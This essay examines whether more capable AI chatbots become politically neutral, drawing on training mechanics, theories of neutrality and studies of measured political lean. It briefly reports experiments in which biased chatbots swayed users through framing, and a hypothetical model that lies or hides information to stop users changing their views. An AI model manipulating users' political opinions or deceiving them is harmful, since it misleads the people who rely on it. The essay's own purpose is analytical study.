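# Does a more capable AI system become politically neutral?

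## What do "capable" and "politically neutral" mean for an AI system?

A large language model, or model for short, is a computer system that learns from a very large amount of text and then produces new text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok run on models. People use them to write software and translate letters, but also to ask what a political party stands for, whether a news story is true, or who has the better case in a political dispute. Because models do so well at mathematics and translation, many users assume their political answers are impartial.

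"Capable" and "politically neutral" each have several ordinary meanings, and how plausible it looks to infer neutrality from capability depends on which meanings a person has in mind. A single example is enough to distinguish them, in which a user in the United States asks a chatbot whether the country should have stricter gun control.

### How people make a model

Developers build a model in stages, and people choose what goes into each one. In the first stage, pretraining, the model starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers. The developer's software feeds it a stretch of text, has it predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word), compares the prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers to make that word slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of words. The model learns the ways people write about guns, for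 example, roughly in the proportions in which they occur in the collection, without anyone typing in an opinion. The developer's staff chose the websites, books and languages in that collection and decided which pages to exclude as spam or abuse. A model trained on many newspaper editorials and few hunting forums will probably learn to write about guns differently from one trained on few editorials and many forums.

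A pretrained model only continues text, and post-training turns it into one that answers questions. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Developers also use written principles and automated graders, which do part of the raters' work. They choose the raters, the raters' instructions and the principles. If they tell raters to mark down any answer that takes a side on gun control, the model will mostly stop taking sides. If the raters happen to find one side's arguments more convincing, the model can drift toward that side without anyone planning it. Fisher, Appel and colleagues, in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, count both the data and the raters among the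 sources of political bias, which they say is often unintentional but sometimes deliberate.

After a model is deployed, the developer, or a business that builds a product on it, can still steer it with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's message. Anthropic, for instance, has used system prompts to keep its models away from subjective political questions. The last layer is filters, separate programs that check the user's message or the model's answer against a fixed list or with a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) and block what they catch. OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard are two examples. Someone has to write the list and set the threshold at which the classifier blocks text. Fisher and colleagues note that such filters, which companies built for safety, do badly at scoring political bias.

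*Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls these decisions "countless" and concludes that nobody can build a model without biased human input. Since a choice is not necessarily biased, the description above supports only the weaker claim that someone's decision at each stage can change the political content of the answers, whether or not that person was thinking about politics.

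A model usually draws each word at random from a set of weighted possibilities, so the same question can get different answers. Jonathan Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, repeatedly asked a very small model from Meta, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One answer concluded that it was not a clear case, another that the evidence suggested it may be one, and a third set out arguments on both sides without reaching a conclusion. A political lean, meaning a measurable tendency to favour one side of a dispute, is therefore a property of many answers taken together. A model could be neutral on average and still give a particular user a slanted reply.

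### Capability, reach and control

Capability here means how well a model performs tasks that people can score by an agreed standard. For example, people can check its answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on a program it wrote. The standard for translation is looser, but bilingual readers will mostly agree on which of two versions is better.

Measuring capability requires agreement on how to score answers, and that agreement exists for only part of the gun-control question. Specialists could mark answers about what federal law requires of a licensed gun dealer, how many people died of gunshot wounds in a given year, and what the research on background checks has found. A more capable model should do better on these questions. There is no agreed way to score answers about how much liberty a society ought to give up to prevent a given number of deaths, because the people who would have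 to agree on the scoring disagree about guns. If "capable" were defined to include good political judgement, a capable model would be politically balanced by definition, but nobody could say which models were capable without first settling the political disputes.

"Powerful" is a worse word than "capable" because people use it to mean a model's ability (as just defined), its reach (how many people use it and how much they rely on it), or its owner's control (how far one company can decide what the model tells everybody).

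A mediocre model in a popular search engine can affect an election more than a brilliant one that is never released, because it reaches more people. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter and colleagues had people talk about politics with several models. The researchers instructed the models to hold a conversation and include their own "subjective thoughts", but did not instruct them to persuade anyone. Afterwards, people of all political orientations were more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. A two-point shift would be 20 people among a thousand users and 200,000 among ten million, even if the model were equally capable in both cases.

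Control also varies separately from ability and reach. The owner of a chatbot can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon and change the reply every user gets to the gun-control question, without changing the model's mathematics scores. A developer that publishes its model's weights (the adjustable numbers) gives up much of this control, since anyone with the hardware can retrain the model and write new instructions for it. People are thinking of ability when they assume that a powerful model must be impartial, but mostly of reach and control when they worry about what it could do to an election.

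### Four senses of neutrality

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as being impartial, "not favoring some political viewpoints over others". That is a sensible starting point, but "favoring" is ambiguous. Political philosophers have argued for decades over a similar ambiguity in the idea of a neutral state. Alan Patten describes it in *Liberal Neutrality* with a simple scheme: the state, with intentions I, adopts policy P, which it can expect to have effects E. Neutrality could be a property of any of the three. For a chatbot, I is what the developer meant to achieve, P is how the model responds to requests, and E is what happens to users and their causes afterwards. A fourth sense, balance of content, concerns only the words of an answer.

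**Neutrality of aim** concerns I. The liberal philosopher John Rawls wrote that on one meaning of neutrality the state must do nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine rather than another". A comprehensive doctrine is a religious, philosophical or moral outlook that covers much of life. *Liberalism and Capabilities* (Lehning, 1990) reports an earlier formulation, in which the state secures for all citizens an equal opportunity to advance any permissible conception of the good. Conceptions that violate the principles of justice are not permissible. So even the classic definition covers only some views, and someone has to decide which.

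Applying this idea to chatbots instead of states changes two things. First, Rawls was writing about institutions that can force people to obey, whereas a company cannot, and it has speech rights of its own. Fisher and colleagues hold that the abstract principles apply to private developers anyway, which seems right for the concepts but leaves open how strong a company's duty is. Second, liberal neutrality is neutrality between ways of life, and it never required a legislature to be neutral about gun control, which is the kind of issue legislatures decide. People who want a neutral chatbot usually want it not to take sides in the policy dispute itself, which is a more demanding standard.

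Judging neutrality by aim alone also counts too many policies as neutral. In Patten's example, legislators don't know whether the majority religion is true, and give it official status only because they expect this to make the state more respected. Their aim and justification are neutral between religions, since neither depends on judging one faith to be better. Yet most people would call the policy plainly non-neutral. Similarly, suppose an AI developer that doesn't care about gun policy finds that most of its paying customers favour stricter gun laws, and trains its model to agree with them to sell more subscriptions. Its aim is neutral in the same limited sense, but every user gets a one-sided answer about gun laws.

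**Neutrality of effect** concerns E. On Patten's definition, a policy violates it by making one conception of the good more or less successful, compared with an appropriate baseline, without an offsetting policy for its rivals. Success can mean popularity (how many people hold the view) or what he calls realizability (how easily those who hold it can act on it). A chatbot might affect popularity by changing the minds of undecided users, and realizability by helping one side's campaigns write better leaflets.

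Joseph Raz, a critic of liberal neutrality, defined neutrality by both effect and motive. In his definition, quoted in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010), a neutral party can affect the fortunes of both sides, "helps or hinders them to an equal degree", and does so because the effect is equal. Raz called this principled neutrality. He used the term by-product neutrality for cases where the equal effect comes about for some other reason. If a chatbot's replies on gun control happened to move as many people one way as the other, that would be by-product neutrality. It would be principled neutrality if the developer had measured the shifts and kept the replies because the shifts were equal.

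Few philosophers defend neutrality of effect as a duty. Rawls gave it up because any set of institutions helps some outlooks gain followers and causes others to lose them. Freeman (2020) writes in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason* that there is no feasible way to make laws neutral in their effects on religion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of state neutrality generally mention the idea only to set it aside. Patten objects that it rules out practically everything, including basic liberties.

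For chatbots there is a further problem, and to my mind a worse one would be hard to find.

A developer could measure how far conversations shift people's voting intentions and train the model until the shift is zero. Stray points out that this would produce a model that works to stop people changing their minds, by arguing against them, hiding information or even lying. The training would penalize any shift, whether the reason for it was good or bad, so the model would fail if a user learned something true about background checks and came to a different view. Likewise, the shift towards Biden in Potter's experiment does not prove that the models were biased, because good arguments rather than slanted ones may have moved people.

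**Neutrality of treatment** is Patten's own proposal, and it concerns P. The state violates it when its policies accommodate some conceptions of the good more than others. He imagines a local authority that opens a field to any team sport. Many people in the town play softball and only a handful play cricket, so the softball players gain a place to play while the cricketers still have too few players for a game. The effects are very unequal, but both groups received the same right to use the field.

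The equivalent for a chatbot is giving the same service to opposed requests. Suppose one user asks for a speech in favour of stricter gun laws and another asks for a speech against them. The model treats them neutrally if it is equally willing to help both and the two speeches have the same depth and quality, a standard that people in the field often call even-handedness. The treatment can be neutral even if one speech is given in a stadium and the other in a school debate. Patten insists that treatment must be measured separately from effects, which can be done here by comparing refusals, length, the number and strength of the arguments, and the warnings attached.

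Patten also describes several ways for a state to treat people equally, which have fairly close counterparts in chatbot design. The state can stay out of an area and leave everyone to general rules, as a chatbot does if it declines every request for political persuasion. It can provide only what nearly everybody finds useful, like a fire service, and a chatbot could limit itself to the text of gun laws and the dates of elections. Or it can help each group in the way that group wants, which for a chatbot means writing speeches for both sides. All of these could count as neutral, but users would find them very different products.

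Equal treatment can also mean treating users equally. Fisher and colleagues call this uniform neutrality and write it as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L). The system M gives about the same answer to question x whether it has information K or L about the user, such as a location in Texas or California. A chatbot with a political lean could still pass this test if it leaned the same way for everyone.

**Balance of content**, which most people look for first, means that a single answer gives each side its due. A speech against gun control fails this test by design, even if the model would have written the opposite speech just as well. If the chatbot instead answers the original question with three arguments for stricter laws and three against, all of similar length and strength, the content is balanced. The aim may still be unbalanced if the developer chose this format after finding that it reduced support for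 new laws. The effect may also be unbalanced, because undecided readers may find one list more convincing. Checking for equal treatment requires asking for both speeches, since the chatbot might write one and decline the other.

None of these has to be all or nothing. Raz wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues take this as encouragement to approximate what they think nobody can fully achieve. This is an odd use of Raz, because on Iwasa's reading he denied that a state could even approximate neutrality between conceptions of the good. His remark about degrees can still be right, but measuring degrees of neutrality requires a baseline, and Raz objected that there are always rival baselines with no rational ground for choosing among them. The problem is most serious for effects, since a chatbot's influence could be compared with that of a newspaper, a search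 engine, or no conversation at all. Treatment is easier to judge because the natural comparison for one speech is the other speech.

### Accuracy and fairness

An accurate answer is not necessarily neutral. Stray observes that a writer can mislead using only true statements, by leaving out key facts, picking convenient examples or framing the facts so that their meaning shifts. A chatbot might answer the gun-control question with correct figures on mass shootings but not mention people who used a gun in self-defence, or do the reverse, and a fact-checker would pass either answer.

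Balance does not guarantee accuracy either. Of the three answers on Gaza, Stray thought the one with arguments on both sides was probably the best default. But that answer also said that "genocide" is not a standard or universally accepted term in international law, when a United Nations convention has defined it since 1948. The two goals can also conflict. When the evidence on a factual point favours one side, a model that treats both sides as equal misinforms its users, but a model that reports the evidence will look partisan to the other side.

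Neutrality also differs from fairness. Iwasa retells an example that Raz took from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two children quarrel and each asks their father for support. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child wins, and if he helps both equally, the same child wins. The father has been neutral, but the younger child has reason to feel unfairly treated. A chatbot is in the father's position if it gives equal help to a rich lobbying group and to a few volunteers on the other side of the gun debate. It may be fairer to help the volunteers more, but a developer who chose to do so would be giving up neutral treatment.

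Fairness problems can also arise under a rule with a neutral aim. Freeman's example is a dress code that bans all headgear, which is no burden to most people but a heavy one to members of some religious minorities. A rule against discussing how firearms work might be unfair in the same way. It may be meant only to prevent violence, but it denies hunters and sport shooters answers they have ordinary reasons to want.

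### What the question asks

The claim that a more capable model is more neutral has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that capability entails neutrality, so no model above some level of ability could have a political lean. A single highly capable model with a clear lean would refute it. The weak version is that capability makes neutrality more likely, so models' leans tend to shrink as they get better at tasks that people can score. Testing this requires comparing many models and separating the effect of ability from that of post-training, because the developers of the most capable models may also put the most effort into post-training them on political topics. Both versions could also be false, and a model's politics could depend on what people put into it. The answer may differ between the senses of neutrality, since a model can get better at writing speeches for both sides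 without its owner's aims becoming neutral.

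## Why would a more capable model not simply be neutral?

People tended to regard machines as impartial long before chatbots existed. Communication researchers call this mental rule of thumb the machine heuristic. S. Shyam Sundar, who introduced the idea in 2008, described it as the thought that if a machine chose a news story, "then it must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". In *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, Waddell (2025) traces the idea to a 2001 experiment in which Sundar and Clifford Nass told some readers that a computer had selected the news and others that a human editor had. Readers rated the computer's selection higher in quality, but not in credibility.

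Assuming that a chatbot is neutral makes some sense. It isn't running for office, has no friends in either party, and has drawn on far more sources than any columnist. For *Action, Ease & Personalization*, Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026) interviewed 53 regular chatbot users in the United States and India. Several of the Americans thought chatbots unbiased because they draw on so many sources. Many of the Indian users saw them as neutral aggregators, while other people in both countries worried about bias. In a Northwestern University study of twenty people, described in CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), participants also thought AI less biased than news publishers. Some reasoned that since they trusted CNN, they could trust an AI answer that cited CNN. Both samples are too small to show how common these views are. The style of the answers probably also makes chatbots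 seem neutral. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) points to the encyclopedic tone, the frequent mentions of "studies", and the habit of presenting an answer as a summary of existing perspectives.

Experiments suggest that the machine heuristic is real but much weaker than Sundar's description implies. Waddell showed 820 people news stories under a human or an AI byline, some on polarizing topics and some mostly about data. The byline made no significant difference on nine of eleven measures, and people rated the human higher on the other two, authenticity and trustworthiness. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a review of 47 studies, likewise found that AI authorship mostly had no effect on credibility or had one only under certain conditions. *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) reports an experiment with 233 people in which those who endorsed the heuristic saw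 more objectivity and less bias in short news posts, both from AI and from human journalists. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of people who use AI chatbots trust news from them, compared with 17% of non-users.

People also accept AI more readily for calculation and prediction than for moral evaluation, according to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026). That is a good instinct, for the reasons below.

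A chatbot is more persuasive when users believe it is neutral, whether or not it is. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT had instructions to argue truthfully for the view of most academic economists. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but by only 0.86, or 28% less, among people who had first read a strongly worded warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. People who read the warning also wrote more and argued back more.

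### The argument

The case against inferring neutrality from capability has four premises:

1. Capability is skill at tasks whose results people can score by an agreed standard.
2. Many political disputes turn on how much weight to give competing values, and there is no agreed standard for scoring that.
3. A model that responds to questions about these disputes has to weigh the values somehow, and it gets its weighting from its training text, its raters and its developer's written policies.
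4. A model can get better at the scored tasks while keeping any of a wide range of weightings.

If these are right, capability alone does not make a model neutral.

The death penalty is a clearer example of the second premise than gun control. Andrew Hall, a political economist quoted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, says that people might agree about the basic facts of the death penalty and still disagree about which values matter most. Two people could accept the same figures on deterrence, cost and wrongful convictions, yet one thinks a murderer deserves to die and the other thinks no state should have the power to execute anyone. Few disputes separate facts from values this clearly, so the premise is limited to "many" disputes.

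A model that declines to answer or lists both sides still depends on choices. Someone had to decide that it should decline, and on which topics. A list needs an order, and a judgement about which arguments are good enough to include. These choices are often small, but the model's skill at mathematics doesn't determine them.

Where the weighting comes from can be written down for a simplified version of post-training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for what reinforcement learning from human feedback approximates:

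π_r(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z_x

Here x is the question and y a possible answer. π_base is the probability that the model gave to y before this training, and π_r is the probability afterwards. The reward r is the score that the answer gets from the reward model, the second model that developers train to predict raters' choices. β sets how strongly the training follows the reward, and Z_x just makes the probabilities add up to one. For two answers a and b to the same question, Z_x cancels, which leaves:

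log [π_r(a) / π_r(b)] = log [π_base(a) / π_base(b)] + β · [r(a) − r(b)]

Suppose pretraining leaves a model twice as likely to write an answer for stricter gun laws as one against them. If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the odds stay at two to one. To make the odds even, the answer against stricter laws has to score higher by exactly (log 2)/β. If the gap is larger, the model will lean the other way. Real training is messier, but the formula implies that a model is neutral only if the lean from the text and the lean from the reward cancel, and nothing in the procedure makes them cancel. A better base model doesn't help by itself. It is trained to predict text, so if the writers of that text lean one way, a better model will reproduce their lean more faithfully.

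*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compares 24 models' scores on RewardBench, the standard test of reward models, with their behaviour on social questions. Models with higher scores did better on questions that had an answer key (a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement). They also tended to avoid stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender the correlation was −0.37, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 24 models. Stereotypes are not party politics, so this is only an analogy, but the pattern is what one would expect if general quality carries over reliably only where people have specified the right answers.

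Capability does not guarantee neutrality, but a capable model may still be neutral because its developer worked to make it so or because opposing influences happened to cancel out. Showing that a particular model is biased therefore requires measuring its answers. The premises also give no reason to think that capability makes a political lean worse, and they leave open the weaker claim that more capable models tend to lean less.

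### How a lean gets in

People have proposed at least five ways a model could acquire a political lean without anyone intending it. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The explanation with the most evidence is **the make-up of the training text**. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training collections of three open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) and used other language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, only 5.4% of the pretraining documents took a political side, but in every collection there were between 1.66 and 2.55 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. In the post-training collections for OLMo 3, the ratios were 4.5 and 6.3. The researchers then asked the models about 239 statements from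 European voting-advice websites. The models' positions on eight policy issues had an average correlation of 0.88 with the positions in their training data.

That number doesn't establish that the text caused the lean. Each correlation rests on eight issues, and the one for Pythia (0.66) was not statistically significant. The positions in the different pretraining collections were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model would probably match another model's data about as well as its own, so the result can't separate the effect of a model's own training data from that of anything else the models have in common. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only an association.

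Christian and colleagues come closer to a causal test. Developers make a reward model by training an existing language model further, so the starting model can affect the result. One developer had built two reward models from the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found the same sort of difference across ten leading reward models. The difference remained when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and they traced it back to the pretrained models, before any rater had been involved. Neither word is partisan, but a preference for one over the other could plausibly affect an answer about gun control.

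**Deference to expert institutions** is a mostly conjectural explanation. Models learn to rely on sources that look credible, such as scientific journals, public health agencies and large newspapers. If the people who write for these institutions lean one way, or if one party has come to reject what they say, a model that follows them will appear to take sides. This is plausible for climate change, but deference does not always favor the same side. DiGiuseppe and Robison drew a set of misconceptions from disagreements between the public and academic economists. Of these, faith in rent control is more common among Democrats, and the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves is more common among Republicans. A model that deferred to economists would contradict some views common in each party, and its apparent overall lean would depend on which questions people asked.

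**The raters' views** must matter to some extent, since the reward in the formula comes from them. Ceron and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on political material made models somewhat less left-leaning, so such training can change a model's lean. It is harder to say how much ordinary raters contribute. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three openly available reward models trained on standard preference data, and all three scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. They suggested that part of the lean in chatbots might come from this stage. Christian and colleagues' results seem to weaken that inference, because the reward models could have inherited the lean from pretraining. The evidence on when the lean appears is also mixed. Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023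 study by Shibani Santurkar and others in which pretrained models were further to the right and moved left in later training, but Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 already leaned in its final direction before post-training. A clean test would train copies of one pretrained model on the choices of raters with different politics.

Another conjecture is that **the agreeable assistant character** affects a model's politics. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, polite and careful not to cause harm. These qualities aren't partisan, but people in the United States tend to associate an emphasis on preventing harm with the left, and a chatbot has few occasions to show qualities they associate with the right, such as piety or physical courage. So a model might drift left by playing this character well. Agreeableness could also make a model's politics depend on the user, since Fisher and colleagues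 cite research showing that people prefer models that reinforce their own views. A model that learned to please would then lean left with one user and right with another, and its average over users might look neutral.

**Training against bigotry** may spill over onto ordinary conservative positions. Zajko (2025), in *Autocompleting inequality*, argues that companies do this training mainly to protect their products from scandals like that of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to produce racist and sexist text. Zajko uses documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published in 2022 and 2023 to describe how they steered raters' work towards non-discrimination, especially on race and gender. In early 2023 conservatives complained that ChatGPT would not condone a racial slur even in an invented scenario where it would save millions of lives.

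The proposed spillover would work by statistical association. If racist posts in the training text often also contain standard conservative views on immigration, a model that learns to avoid the racism may become more cautious about those views too. Far-left text that praises violence might appear less often alongside ordinary progressive views, in which case there would be no matching effect on the left. Zajko's documents show that the training took place and why, but they don't test for spillover. There is some reason to doubt it, since the five leading reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined in detail scored stereotypes about race and religion lower than answers that avoided them, but scored stereotypes about gender and occupation higher. If avoidance doesn't reliably carry over from race to gender, one can't assume that it carries over from slurs to tax policy or border control.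 One could test for spillover by training the same model with and without the anti-bigotry examples and comparing how the two versions handle mainstream conservative requests.

### Would a better reasoner not just find the truth?

The most natural objection is that what is true doesn't depend on political party. A model that reasons better will be right more often, so its partisan errors should also become less common.

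This is largely right for factual disputes, and it is consistent with the argument from capability. It is harder to defend for disputes about values, even if there are moral truths. Suppose there is a correct answer about whether the state may execute murderers, and a very capable model finds it. The model would then side with one party against the other, so it would not be neutral even if it were right. Developers also could not train it towards that answer the way they train it towards correct proofs, because they would first have to agree on what the answer is.

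Fulay and colleagues' main experiment bears on the factual half of the objection, because it tested whether training a model purely on truth would leave it politically balanced. They trained pretrained Pythia models in three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, as reward models to score true statements high and false ones low. The training data came from four sets: questions designed to elicit common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), claims about entities in Wikipedia (FEVER), school science (SciQ), and about 4,000 very obvious facts and falsehoods generated by other models. They then had each reward model score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

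In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average. The lean usually grew with model size. The researchers had expected no lean, so they looked for other causes. They searched the training data for political content, found very little (about 2% in TruthfulQA and under 1% elsewhere), and removed it before training. They also trained a crude model that looks only at runs of up to three words, to see whether left-leaning and true statements shared a style. A shared style might account for the result on the generated facts, but not on the other three datasets.

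Something other than truth seems to be involved in at least some of the truth-trained models' political preferences. The breakdown by topic doesn't fit very well with the explanation that the left is more often right about the facts. The models favoured the left far more strongly on labour unions than on climate change, where one would expect a knowledge of science to help. They also preferred the right-leaning statements on the death penalty, another topic on which school science has little bearing.

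The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were tiny by current standards and only scored statements, unlike a chatbot that can set out evidence and check its own reasoning. The political statements came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and could have carried that model's slant. Later work has not repeated the experiment, but it suggests an explanation that Fulay and colleagues did not test. The lean may have been in the models from the start and come through when they learned to give scores. Christian and colleagues showed that reward models keep values from the pretrained models they start from, and Ceron and colleagues found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the Pile, the collection that Pythia was trained on. If the lean was there from the start, we can learn little about truth itself from the experiment, but it does show that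 training on true statements was not enough to remove a lean.

### Could a smart model correct its own lean?

A more sophisticated objection is that models do pick up political leans, but a capable enough model would correct them. A person who knows she grew up in a liberal city can ask herself whether she is being fair to the other side. Similarly, a model that reasons well could notice that its first draft gives conservatives weaker arguments, and improve them. On this view, current models lean because they aren't yet smart enough.

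This seems correct as a description of what models could do. Writing the best case for a position that a model's training disfavours takes skill, but the model can use the same skill to add a slant as well as remove one. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) reports an experiment in which deliberately biased chatbots often tried to persuade users by shifting how they framed a topic. To reframe an issue subtly, a model needs to understand how each side sees it, and it needs the same understanding to be fair. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* describes another experiment, in which researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to write summaries with a liberal or a conservative framing. The liberal summaries moved readers of every political group towards more liberal opinions, while the conservative ones had a significant effect only on conservatives.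 In both experiments, people chose the slant and the model carried it out.

Even a model with the best instructions needs some idea of what "corrected" means. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a training method that makes the choice of meaning unusually easy to see. An automated judge rates the political bias of each answer from 1 to 5, using a left-leaning and a right-leaning example for comparison. An answer in the middle earns 4 points, one a step to either side earns 2, and one at either end earns 1. The scoring is reasonable, but people chose the points, and the comparison examples help fix where the middle is. A capable model will presumably learn this scoring quickly, but if people had placed the middle further left or right, the same model would have learned that instead.

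A model without such a standard has more trouble checking itself, because it judges its draft with the same weighting that produced it. Fisher and colleagues warn that self-analysis could amplify a bias instead of reducing it. Whether it does will depend on the kind of bias. Unequal length or an extra warning is easy to spot, but the omission of a fact the model considers irrelevant is much harder, because it will look like good editing.

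So the self-correction argument supports the claim that if a developer wants even-handedness and can say what it consists of, a more capable model should get closer to it. This matters a great deal in practice, but the improvement depends partly on the developer's aim.

### Is full neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues hold that no AI system can be fully neutral, however capable it is and however hard its developer tries. This is a stronger claim than the argument from capability requires, and some steps in their case for it are weaker than others.

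They begin by claiming that it is impossible to avoid taking some kind of position on any political topic, because even the idea of neutrality affirms values such as tolerance and civility. Neutrality does rest on values, and somebody who thinks tolerance is a vice will not accept a tolerant chatbot as impartial. But a chatbot can commit to hearing both sides on gun control without taking a position on gun control. Their argument shows that neutrality has limits in extreme cases, where a group rejects the terms on which others get a hearing. Ceron and colleagues give a starker example, noting that equal opportunity for every opinion might extend to defenses of Nazism.

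The next step in the argument is that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is also a political view. This is a convincing objection to equating neutrality with centrism, since a chatbot that always recommends the compromise favours people who like compromises. It has little force if neutrality means even-handed treatment, because a model can write equally good speeches for and against stricter gun laws without finding the midpoint between them.

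Fisher and colleagues then argue that inaction implicitly favours the stronger side. The father in Raz's example above, who stays out of his children's quarrel, is one case, and they add that a neutral stance in an international conflict often benefits the stronger nation. Their claim is often true, but it is an objection to neutrality of effect, which most defenders of neutrality had already given up, and not to equal treatment. It does show that a refusal can look neutral and still favour one side, because a large campaign can hire a speechwriter when the chatbot declines to help and a small one may not be able to.

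The weakest part of the case is the last theoretical step, which holds that nobody can establish that a system is neutral, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intent. A system could be neutral even if nobody could confirm it. Courts and historians also regularly make reasonable judgements about intent from documents, and a developer's instructions to raters are the same sort of evidence. The argument also leaves out equal treatment, which outsiders can check without knowing anyone's intent or the eventual consequences.

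The technical part of the argument relies on the human bias in data and ratings described above. That bias makes neutrality difficult, but the product need not be equally biased, since different people's biases can offset each other and developers can measure and correct what remains. Fisher and colleagues call the complete removal of bias an "unsolved research challenge", which is a weaker claim than impossibility. They also cite the randomness of models' output. This randomness prevents developers from guaranteeing that every answer will be neutral, but it doesn't by itself make a model lean to one side over many answers.

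Together, the steps make a good case against perfect neutrality in every sense at once, but a much weaker one against a high degree of equal treatment. Fisher and colleagues would probably accept this, since most of their paper is about eight ways to approximate neutrality.

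## Do the leading chatbots lean politically, and how can anyone tell?

Schaul (2026) put 30 political questions to six models for The Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, and 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had estimated in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. The tests covered different versions of the model, but most of the gap probably comes from which responses they counted. The Post counted answers to political questions, limited to 30 words each, while OpenAI counted responses to everything people ask ChatGPT, including requests for recipes and computer code. If one message in a thousand were political and ChatGPT gave slanted replies to a tenth of those, the overall rate would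 be 0.01%.

A claim that a chatbot leans politically means little unless you know how researchers measured it. They have given chatbots questionnaires, shown the chatbots' answers to the public, made opposite requests, graded replies to loaded questions and set ordinary writing tasks. These methods test different senses of neutrality, and some of the results conflict.

### Questionnaires

The oldest method is to give a model a test written for people. The Political Compass, a website launched in 2001, presents 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It converts the answers into a position on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. Researchers paste the propositions into a chatbot one by one, require it to choose one of the four answers, and enter the results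 on the website.

Models nearly always score left of centre on political tests. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the Compass and two similar tests to 26 models, ten times each. About 96% of the models scored in the libertarian-left quarter of the Compass, and their scores hardly changed from one run to the next. Many of those models are now old, but Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, also got left-leaning scores from all six models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the Compass and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

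A repeatable score may still not measure what its label suggests. Sakhawat and colleagues compared the Compass's social axis with another test that measures attitudes to state authority separately from attitudes to culture. Scores on the social axis barely correlated with attitudes to authority (0.05), but they did correlate with cultural progressivism (−0.64, negative because the Compass puts libertarians at the low end). A model that the Compass labels "libertarian" is therefore mostly one that gives progressive answers about culture.

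A score near the centre is also hard to interpret. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked out the website's hidden scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers. They found that 18 propositions affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about free markets and multinationals, affects neither. A model that picks answers at random will score in the exact centre on average, so a small model that barely understands the questions can appear moderate.

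Debevc and colleagues then gave the test to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 300 versions, varying the instructions, the language, the answer format and the order of the options. Most of the models still leaned libertarian-left on average, but these changes considerably affected their scores, as did having a model reason in its own words before choosing. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists paraphrasing, the order of the labels and the model's version among the factors that have shifted scores in other studies. These findings are consistent with the stable scores reported by Sakhawat and colleagues, who repeated the same wording each time.

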